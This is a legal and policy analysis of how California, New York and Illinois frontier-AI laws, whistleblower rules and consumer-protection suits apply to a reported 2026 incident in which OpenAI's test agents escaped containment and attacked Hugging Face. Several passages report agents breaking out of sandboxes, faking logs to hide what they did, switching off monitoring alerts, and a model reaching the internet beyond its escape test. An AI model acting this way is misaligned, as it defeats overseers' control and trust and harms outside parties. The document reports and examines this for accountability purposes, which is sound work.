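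KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statutory wording is narrower. It excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer in order to defeat its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack. It hadn't asked them to leave the test environment, attack a real company or falsify records of what they had done.

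An earlier Anthropic test fits the exception better. In April a researcher challenged a version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, and it did. The researcher had asked for an escape, so any tricks the model used to get out would probably be exempt. But the model then went on to reach the wider internet, which was more than the researcher had asked for.

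OpenAI could reply that a developer who runs a hacking test with the safety filters off is inviting the model to defeat every control it meets, including the developer's own. That reading is possible, but it would broaden the exception so much that almost any test of a dangerous ability could excuse almost any deception during the test.

OpenAI has a better defence in the requirement that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute doesn't specify a baseline for the increase or how a developer should measure the risk, and either OpenAI or an attorney general might win a dispute over it. OpenAI could argue that agents who cheat on a test by breaking into one company's servers are far from killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. An attorney general could answer that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company and hidden some of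 what they did, and that the same behaviour aimed at a hospital or a power grid could do catastrophic damage.

So KQED's conclusion may well be correct, but the evaluation exception is a weak reason for it. Snow also gave his view before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs. If OpenAI did not know about the logs in July, its 15 days would have started when it found out.

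### The same attack in New York and Illinois

Neither of the other laws was in force in July, and they probably wouldn't have changed the result if they had been. Both states use California's four categories almost word for word, including the exception for evaluations, and the 72-hour deadline applies only to events that must be reported.

The reasonable-belief test could matter if the deception category applied. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, two months before the attack. If that activity was enough to support a reasonable belief that models were deceiving the company in the way the statute describes, a developer in New York or Illinois would have had to report it within three days, even without being certain. But New York's act might not cover an unreleased model that existed only on a developer's computers in another state.

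New York's original wording would probably have covered the attack. Alston & Bird's summary of the act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 lists unauthorised access, misuse of a model and "a critical control failure" among the reportable events. A break-in at another company by a developer's test models would ordinarily count as a control failure. Four months before the attack, the March 2026 amendment replaced that wording with California's.

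In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports among the bill's requirements. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the attack through "multiple state pathways". He didn't identify a particular clause, and he has an interest in defending his own bill. But SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, and an auditor might have noticed weak monitoring before the attack.

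### More than 80 losses of control

The Hugging Face attack was one case among many. According to the complaint the state filed against OpenAI over the attack in November, the company had told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports, citing the Attorney General's office, that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

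The number comes from one side of a lawsuit, although the state presents it as OpenAI's own admission. The complaint's opening pages do not define a loss of control, so the total may include agents that briefly reached a website they shouldn't have as well as serious intrusions. Some of the incidents were plainly serious. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases holding health information, and that a swarm of them gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

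The total also doesn't mean that OpenAI broke the reporting rule 80 times. SB 53 required the company to report a loss of control only if it injured someone, did catastrophic damage or involved a kind of deception the law covers. A developer could comply fully without reporting any of the 80 to the state.

The Attorney General learned the number through an investigation that followed an attack its victim had made public. Even then, the state had trouble getting details. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If agents had broken into a company with weaker security and it had never noticed, the state might not have investigated or learned the number.

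### Whether near misses should count

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't. California's definition leaves out nearly all of them, and there are reasonable arguments for that.

One reason to limit reporting is that too many reports would be as useless as too few. Models misbehave in small ways all the time during testing, and a state office with a few specialists could spend its time reading about trivial failures and miss a serious one. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law on similar grounds, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

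Another argument for the exception for evaluations is that it protects developers who look hard for bad behaviour. A developer can't find out whether a model is able to hack, lie or escape without giving it the chance to try. If every alarming result produced a document that could reach the Attorney General, company lawyers might recommend gentler or fewer tests. The public would then be less safe, even though fewer incidents were reported.

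The case for covering near misses is that catastrophes are rare, so a reporting system that covers only catastrophes collects almost no information until it is too late to use it. SB 53's findings describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities "emerge", which normally happens before anyone dies. Scott Singer's team at the Carnegie Endowment (cited in the previous section as Ziosi) expects incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and concludes that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

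Leaving disclosure to the companies also puts the more open ones at a disadvantage. A company that publishes a failure invites bad press and perhaps an investigation, while a competitor that keeps quiet avoids both. When KQED published its article in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI didn't prove they had had no failures, and Meta has since disclosed incidents too. Requiring every developer to report the same events would remove that disadvantage.

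The worry about volume looks weaker given the OpenAI figure. A state office could manage eighty reports from one of the largest developers, although a legal duty would probably produce more, since companies would report doubtful cases to be safe. The worry about testing is harder to dismiss, but it applies mainly to failures that stay inside a test. A rule could exempt those and still require a report whenever a model gets into an outsider's computer without permission. The Hugging Face incident would have been reportable under that rule on the first day. Regulators of self-driving cars similarly require reports of crashes that fall far short of a catastrophe.

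A change of this kind would need new legislation in California. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom responded to criticism after the attack by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and OpenAI's leadership has called for a stronger law. But the Department of Technology's yearly review of the law's definitions doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and California legislators don't appear to have introduced a bill in 2026 to widen it. In September, Senator Scott Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois acts instead asked the companies to agree among themselves, with independent verification, to slow the development of more powerful models, according to his office.

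New York may be able to require reports of near misses without new legislation. The RAISE Act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, so the office could try to add this one by regulation. It is less certain that a company would face a penalty for ignoring such a rule. The act's penalty for unreported incidents covers only the four existing categories that the reporting section itself requires companies to report. The Attorney General would probably have to argue that a missing near-miss report was a document the company had to "transmit" under the act, and a developer could contest that in court.

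## Whistleblower protections and who they cover

California learned of OpenAI's 80 losses of control through an investigation that began after a victim went public. Many violations, such as the shortened test in the earlier example, have no victim to come forward. To learn of these, the state may depend on a whistleblower, an insider who reports the problem to a person or agency that can act on it.

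Insiders can raise D, the chance that the state discovers a violation, even if each is unlikely to report it. Suppose ten employees know about the shortened test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In the earlier worked example, a 5% chance of discovery made the expected cost of a $1 million fine $8,000, and a 40% chance would make it about $64,000. If each employee's chance of reporting drops to 1%, the chance that anyone does drops to about 10%. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because all ten see how the company treats the first person who complains, and one dismissal could deter the other nine from reporting.

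An insider can also make a lawsuit easier to win. Whether a company has broken a promise can depend on what its decision-makers concluded, as with OpenAI's promise not to release a model it judges too risky. Someone who was in the meeting could tell the state what they concluded.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that insiders matter this much. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* calculates from Justice Department statistics that tips led to nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and federal fraud law, unlike SB 53, pays informants a share of the recovery.

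An employee considering speaking up has to know whether the law covers her job and her concern, whom she can safely tell, and what a court would do for her if the company retaliated. She also has to weigh that protection against the risk to her career and her shares, which can be worth far more than her salary. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have given him little help. Employees of private AI companies can often sell their shares only in sales the company arranges, so the company keeps some power over them even after the shares vest.

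### California's two sets of rules

SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code, which already protected whistleblowers in all industries. The new rules protect fewer people but let them report a wider range of concerns.

| | SB 53's whistleblower section | General California law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees |
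| What they may report | A breach of SB 53, or a catastrophic risk that puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial" danger | A violation of any law, including SB 53 |
| What they must believe | They need reasonable cause to believe it | Same |
| Whom they may tell | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an investigation or hearing, a person with authority over them, or another employee who can investigate or correct the problem |

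The first column follows the text of Labor Code section 1107.1 on FindLaw. The definition of a covered employee and the description of the general law come from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI thinks the wording probably reaches most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the safety team, or even to the few members of that team who deal with catastrophic risk. Security staff have a reasonable claim to be included because preventing the theft of model weights is a security engineer's job, and the whistleblower rules count such a theft as a critical safety incident even if it leads only to property loss. Those rules define the term slightly more broadly than the incident-reporting rules do.

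The general law protects every employee who reports a violation, so the narrow definition matters less. Suppose an engineer who manages the company's computers notices that the test programs stopped after four days. She isn't on the safety team, but she can report the broken promise to the Attorney General, and the general law forbids the company to punish her.

The engineer is in a weaker position if nobody has broken the law, for example because the company's framework allows it to release a dangerous model. A covered employee may report that danger, but neither set of rules protects the engineer if she does. Even a covered employee's report might achieve little because, as LawAI points out, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when the company has done nothing illegal.

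Neither rule requires the employee to be right, but whether she has "reasonable cause" depends partly on how clearly the company wrote its framework. If the framework promised three weeks of testing and she sees the company test for four days, she can easily form a reasonable belief that it broke its promise. If the framework promised only "appropriate" testing, she has to judge whether four days was appropriate, and she loses her protection if a court finds her belief unreasonable. Vague frameworks therefore make violations riskier for staff to report, as well as harder to prove.

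The high threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk limits protection for reports of danger. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person. Employees can still report a risk before anyone is hurt. A covered employee at OpenAI who saw agents escape and fake their logs could have reported it to the Attorney General straight away, even if the company had no duty to report it. She would have needed to reasonably believe that the same behaviour could lead to a catastrophe, and to make that estimate herself with her job at stake.

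### Contracts, anonymous reports and retaliation suits

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce any policy or contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. Another clause forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting violations under the general law. A developer breaks the statute by adopting such a contract, even if it never enforces it. This is useful because, as Sayidali and colleagues report, a federal audit office found in March 2026 that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when unenforceable, since employees don't know the agreements can't be enforced. California also requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, for example by posting a notice at work or sending a written one each year.

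The ban covers only reports to the recipients the law lists. It doesn't stop a company from making its staff promise not to talk to journalists, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even if the danger is imminent.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporting employee monthly on its investigation and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any accused in the report. This quarterly sharing makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

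Anonymity may not survive in practice. If only ten people know about a shortened test, a manager can probably work out who complained, and LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly forbid the company to try. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but if the company identifies and punishes her, she needs reasonable cause for that belief to sue. An honest employee with weak evidence can therefore be left without a claim under SB 53.

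The rules on proof in a lawsuit favour the employee. Suppose a covered employee tells the Attorney General about the shortened test in March and the company fires her in April, citing poor performance. She has to show only that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can make the company pay her legal fees.

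A whistleblower can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force while the company appeals. This may be the most valuable remedy in the section, because an employee who wins damages after three years has still lost that time working in a fast-moving field.

According to LawAI, the state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. A company that wants to hide a violation therefore has more reason to fear the employee's own lawsuit than the state's fine for retaliation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for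 lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for bringing claims. This criticism is partly fair, because although the section provides for legal fees and court orders, and the employee can also seek damages, it doesn't mention lost shares, which may be the employee's largest loss.

The ban on retaliation has an advantage over the rest of SB 53 because it applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A covered employee at a well-funded start-up can sue over her dismissal even though the state could not seek a penalty for the incident she reported.

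### Who lost protection before the bill passed

SB 53 began largely as a whistleblower bill. The 27 March version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covered whistleblowers and a public computing project, with none of the transparency duties that later became central to the law. The legislature narrowed the whistleblower part as the rest of the bill grew. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

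All employees can report violations of SB 53 under the general law, and before SB 53 there were no such violations to report, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the result. The criticism is much stronger for contractors, because neither set of California rules covers them. LawAI suggests that a full-time contractor on a long engagement might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and other safety tests.

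Outside evaluators have no protection from retaliation either. A company can punish them by withdrawing the model access they need for their work. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a company could use its terms of service to do this to a tester who finds something inconvenient. An evaluator may therefore soften a report so that the company invites it back.

### Illinois and New York

The Illinois Act also protects whistleblowers, but its framework duty won't yet apply in 2027. An employee who reports that year that a developer ignored its framework may therefore be describing a breach of California's law only. From 2028, Illinois will depend a little less on insiders, because its yearly audits could uncover some of what California would learn only if an employee spoke up.

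New York's RAISE Act itself gives whistleblowers no protection, although published summaries disagree about this. *New York's RAISE Act*, a law-firm guide from 2 January (Loring, 2026), lists a ban on retaliation against employees who tell the developer or the Attorney General about a serious risk. The guide was based on the statute as the governor signed it in December and the changes lawmakers had announced by then. The amendment she signed in March went further and replaced the entire original article. The new article has no section on employees or retaliation, according to both the amendment's text from the New York State Legislature and the New York State Senate's list of the article's sections.

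But New York's employees still have rights under other laws, which the amended act preserves. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. An engineer outside the safety team who wants to report a dangerous but lawful release would probably be better off in New York than in California.

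California's advantage in learning what happens inside a company is smaller than a comparison of SB 53 and the RAISE Act alone would suggest. But SB 53 still gives covered employees some things the RAISE Act does not, including an anonymous reporting channel and regular reports to directors.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. The facts are disputed, but the case is a useful test of who can rely on SB 53.

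OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not publicly described the violations in any detail.

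The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for putting safety first, and each described a different reason that the company had given:

- Korbak was the technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research. He said OpenAI told him that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the attack, and was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the researchers' letter said that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
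- Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. She said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

METR declined to comment on the firings.

Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees. They helped investigate a serious loss of control, which is close to a core example of "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Wang also worked on safety, but whether she qualifies depends more on how broadly a court reads the definition. All three would need employment contracts governed by California law.

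The subject of their communications is harder to judge because nobody has published them. Some of what Korbak discussed with METR might have qualified. If he told METR about the faked logs, for example, and reasonably believed that OpenAI had failed to report a deception that the law covers, he was passing on information about a possible violation. Balesni's work on monitoring sounds more like general safety policy, which may not reveal a specific danger or a breach of SB 53. Wang's account of her dismissal doesn't involve a report to anyone.

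The biggest obstacle to a whistleblower claim is that the researchers gave the information to METR, a private nonprofit. SB 53 does not protect what they told METR because it isn't the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a fellow employee. The general law doesn't help either, since METR isn't a government agency or a public body. Korbak would have had a much better claim if he had sent the same information to the Attorney General.

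The researchers might still have a case if they had raised a qualifying concern with a manager before OpenAI fired them and could show that this report contributed to the decision. The burden of proof would then pass to OpenAI. The company might struggle to produce clear and convincing evidence if Korbak is right that it gave him no written reasons, though records of repeated policy violations could help it. The letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety leadership can't be the protected report, because they wrote it after losing their jobs. None of them appears to have filed a retaliation claim by early December 2026.

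One reasonable argument for leaving outside evaluators off the list of recipients is that they may see security flaws and trade secrets, and a company that couldn't discipline staff for careless sharing might not invite them at all. But the public learned about the faked logs from METR and Redwood's report, not from anything OpenAI sent to the state. OpenAI also promised in September to give outside evaluators more access. If it does, more of what the public knows about these companies will depend on conversations that the law doesn't protect.

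The dismissals could reduce reporting no matter who is right about the reasons for them. In their letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. An OpenAI research leader replied in an internal memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. Employees who can't see the evidence may be unsure which account to believe and find it safer to say nothing. In the ten-employee example, this uncertainty could lower each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 1% without any change in the law.

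### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. LawAI traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements. The bill also followed an open letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many AI risks aren't yet illegal.

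The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger wouldn't have to meet a threshold of 50 deaths, and protection wouldn't be limited to safety staff. If the bill had been law, an OpenAI employee who warned the government before the Hugging Face attack that the test environment was insecure could have relied on it without predicting a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration.

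Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, call the proposal the strongest so far but identify three gaps. It would make a gagging contract unenforceable against a whistleblower but, unlike federal securities rules, wouldn't punish the company for imposing one. It leaves out unpaid testers and academics. It also doesn't specify whether taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation, which a court might take years to decide. California's law is already stronger on gagging contracts for covered employees, since it makes adopting one a violation.

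The bill might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers. It protects reports made inside the company or to outside authorities, and a private evaluator such as METR would not clearly count as an outside authority.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has progressed slowly. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed the bill's May 2025 referral to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee as the latest action, and only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it. Twenty-two groups have written to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

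In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But POGO (2026), a government watchdog group, reported in September that the Senate had failed, by 50 votes to 46, to bring its version of the bill to the floor. The group expected that the House and Senate might negotiate the final text without a Senate floor debate, in which case it would include the protections only if the negotiators added them. By early December, neither the original whistleblower bill nor the amendment had become law.

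## Whether attorneys general sue, and under which law

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalty, so if an employee tells him about a shortened test and he decides not to sue, no other official can seek it. His decision affects S, the chance that the state sues and wins, in the expected-cost formula.

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had not announced a suit seeking that penalty. He had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but under two much older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance.

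### One office decides

California usually lets more parties sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, district attorneys and the lawyers of some cities and counties can seek penalties too. In 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney used it against websites that generate fake nude images with AI. Private parties can sue under it if they have lost money or property, but they can't collect penalties. SB 53 doesn't let local officials seek penalties, and also bars cities and counties from regulating the same risks, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

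There are good reasons to have a single enforcer. Frontier AI frameworks are technical and often vague, and California's 58 district attorneys might interpret the same sentence in many ways. A competitor with a right to sue could also use the law to delay a rival's release. But if the Attorney General is busy, uninterested or friendly to the industry, nobody enforces the law. Outsiders may not find out, because the Attorney General's office often won't confirm or deny an investigation.

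Voters in all three states choose their attorney general every four years, most recently in November 2026. An elected official has some reason to prefer a case with an obvious victim to a dispute over one row of a table in a safety framework. Nolan suggested in February that the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex might become the first test of SB 53, but ten months later California had brought no case over it. Bonta's lawyers may have studied the allegation and found it weak, or they may have had more urgent work. His office was also pursuing dozens of lawsuits against the federal government.

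It isn't clear how much money or staff California devotes to SB 53. The OpenAI complaint gives a rough idea of what a large case requires. The California Department of Justice lists eight lawyers on it under Bonta, and at least one of them also appears on the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the genetic testing company 23andMe. Frontier AI cases therefore seem to compete with privacy cases for the same staff. The defendant, OpenAI, is worth over $850 billion, according to a complaint by the Florida Attorney General.

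The office also needs people who understand the technology. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes Bonta's plan to hire an AI expert and technologists for investigations. They would have found a lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex difficult, because it could have depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself had no robust way to test. The state can pay outside experts, but many of the best-informed people work for the developers or rely on them for access to models.

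New York partly addresses this problem. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services will charge its costs to the companies it oversees, so it should be less exposed to budget cuts than an ordinary team of state lawyers. Its staff should also learn from incident reports between lawsuits. The office's size is still unclear, and it can fine companies only for failing to register. If a company violates its framework or hides an incident, the office has to persuade the Attorney General to sue. Attorney General Letitia James's new AI unit may make it easier for the two offices to work together.

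### From a letter to a lawsuit

Attorneys general were suing OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Florida sued on 1 June 2026 over harm that it blames on ChatGPT. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the state relies on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, public nuisance law and several other general laws. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and has also personally sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At least eight states had sued over the chatbot by November, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

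After the attack in July, attorneys general also began to ask how OpenAI tests its models. Fifteen of them wrote to the company in August, telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that such tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the signatories, none of whom represents California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws. The fifteen therefore had no such law to cite and instead suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. All fifteen are Republicans, while the attorneys general of those three states are Democrats, so the interest in enforcement isn't confined to one party.

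A letter can't compel a company to act, but Alabama soon followed it with a subpoena, a formal legal demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced the subpoena on 24 August. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

OpenAI was testing the experimental model internally when its agents got out, but both announcements describe the incident loosely. Pennsylvania's describes OpenAI as having "released" the model, and Alabama's title calls the attack a data breach. That the model was still in internal testing could matter in court, because consumer protection laws mostly concern what a company sells to people or tells them. They are harder to apply to an experiment that no customer knew about, unless the company had made public claims about how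 it runs its experiments.

California announced a formal investigation in early September. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He also said he was watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that doesn't include SB 53. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, as the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) confirms.

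CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating possible consumer protection violations and had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Private groups sued before California did. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. As its title indicates, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a request for a court order, not penalties. To get the order, the nonprofits will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which can be difficult for a campaign group.

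Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, about seven weeks after his subpoena and four months after Hugging Face announced the attack, which is fast for a case this complex.

### What California alleges

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

The California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by giving assurances that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state says that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment, and broke its own internal policies. Boone adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring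 off.

The Unfair Competition Law makes deception relatively easy to prove. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but not that the company meant to mislead them or that anyone lost money. The law can also cover statements about a company's internal conduct. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a case under the law over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The court treated the statements as commercial speech because they could influence customers, rejecting Nike's argument that it was taking part in a public debate. OpenAI's assurances about its test environment look similar to Nike's statements.

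The case will depend heavily on OpenAI's exact words, because vague wording protects the company, as it does under SB 53. A promise of constant oversight is a factual claim that logs and witnesses could disprove. If the company wrote only that it takes safety seriously or has strong safeguards, its lawyers can argue that no reasonable reader would take this as a specific promise.

The state also argues that the tests were unlawful because they endangered the public, regardless of what OpenAI had said about them. Bonta stated the rule at his press conference: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

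If a court accepts the state's argument, California's older laws will impose a duty of care that the legislature left out of SB 53. OpenAI could reply that judges shouldn't create a duty that legislators chose not to enact. The California Supreme Court partly answered that objection in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). It held that a company can't be liable for unfair competition if the legislature has permitted its conduct, but it distinguished permitting conduct from merely failing to prohibit it. Although SB 53 doesn't prohibit careless testing, it doesn't appear to permit it.

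Finally, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The caption cites no separate law against obstruction, so the accusation probably serves to show why the state needs a court's help. The figure of 80 losses of control, the state's most striking evidence, came from OpenAI itself. That is somewhat at odds with the accusation, though the company could have disclosed the number while withholding the details, which is roughly what the state alleges.

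The lawsuit should help the state get those details. In a civil case, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a company that refuses. Even a case with modest penalties can therefore uncover violations the state didn't know about when it sued. In the formula, this would raise D, the chance of discovery, as well as S.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

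Some evidence supports the first part of this reply. The nonprofits' complaint describes incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Johnson notes that METR told Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain them with written instructions. A court deciding whether OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable might compare them with its competitors' precautions. But if OpenAI misled the public about its own tests, the fact that other companies' tests were equally insecure isn't a defence. Pusateri's published remarks don't address the claim that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight and failed to provide them.

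### Penalties, profits and court orders

The Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law give the state different powers from SB 53.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney General only, for the civil penalty | Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers; private parties who lost money or property, but not for penalties | Public authorities; private parties only if the nuisance injures them in a special way |
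| What they must show | One of the failures the statute lists, such as breaking the framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Other remedies | None in the penalty section | An order to stop the practice; return of money to those who lost it; for the Attorney General, surrender of profits | An order to remove the hazard or pay for its removal |

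California is asking for nearly everything in the last two columns. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of profits. Barmann reports that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement (removing the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". Equitable relief doesn't normally include damages.

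How a maximum of $2,500 for each violation compares with SB 53's $1 million depends on how a court counts violations. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

The maximum penalty is very different if a court counts people. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted the people who heard a company's false claims rather than the claims themselves. Later courts have treated this as one of several methods and chosen whichever suits the facts. If a court found that a misleading statement by OpenAI had reached 100,000 Californians (an invented number), the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant.

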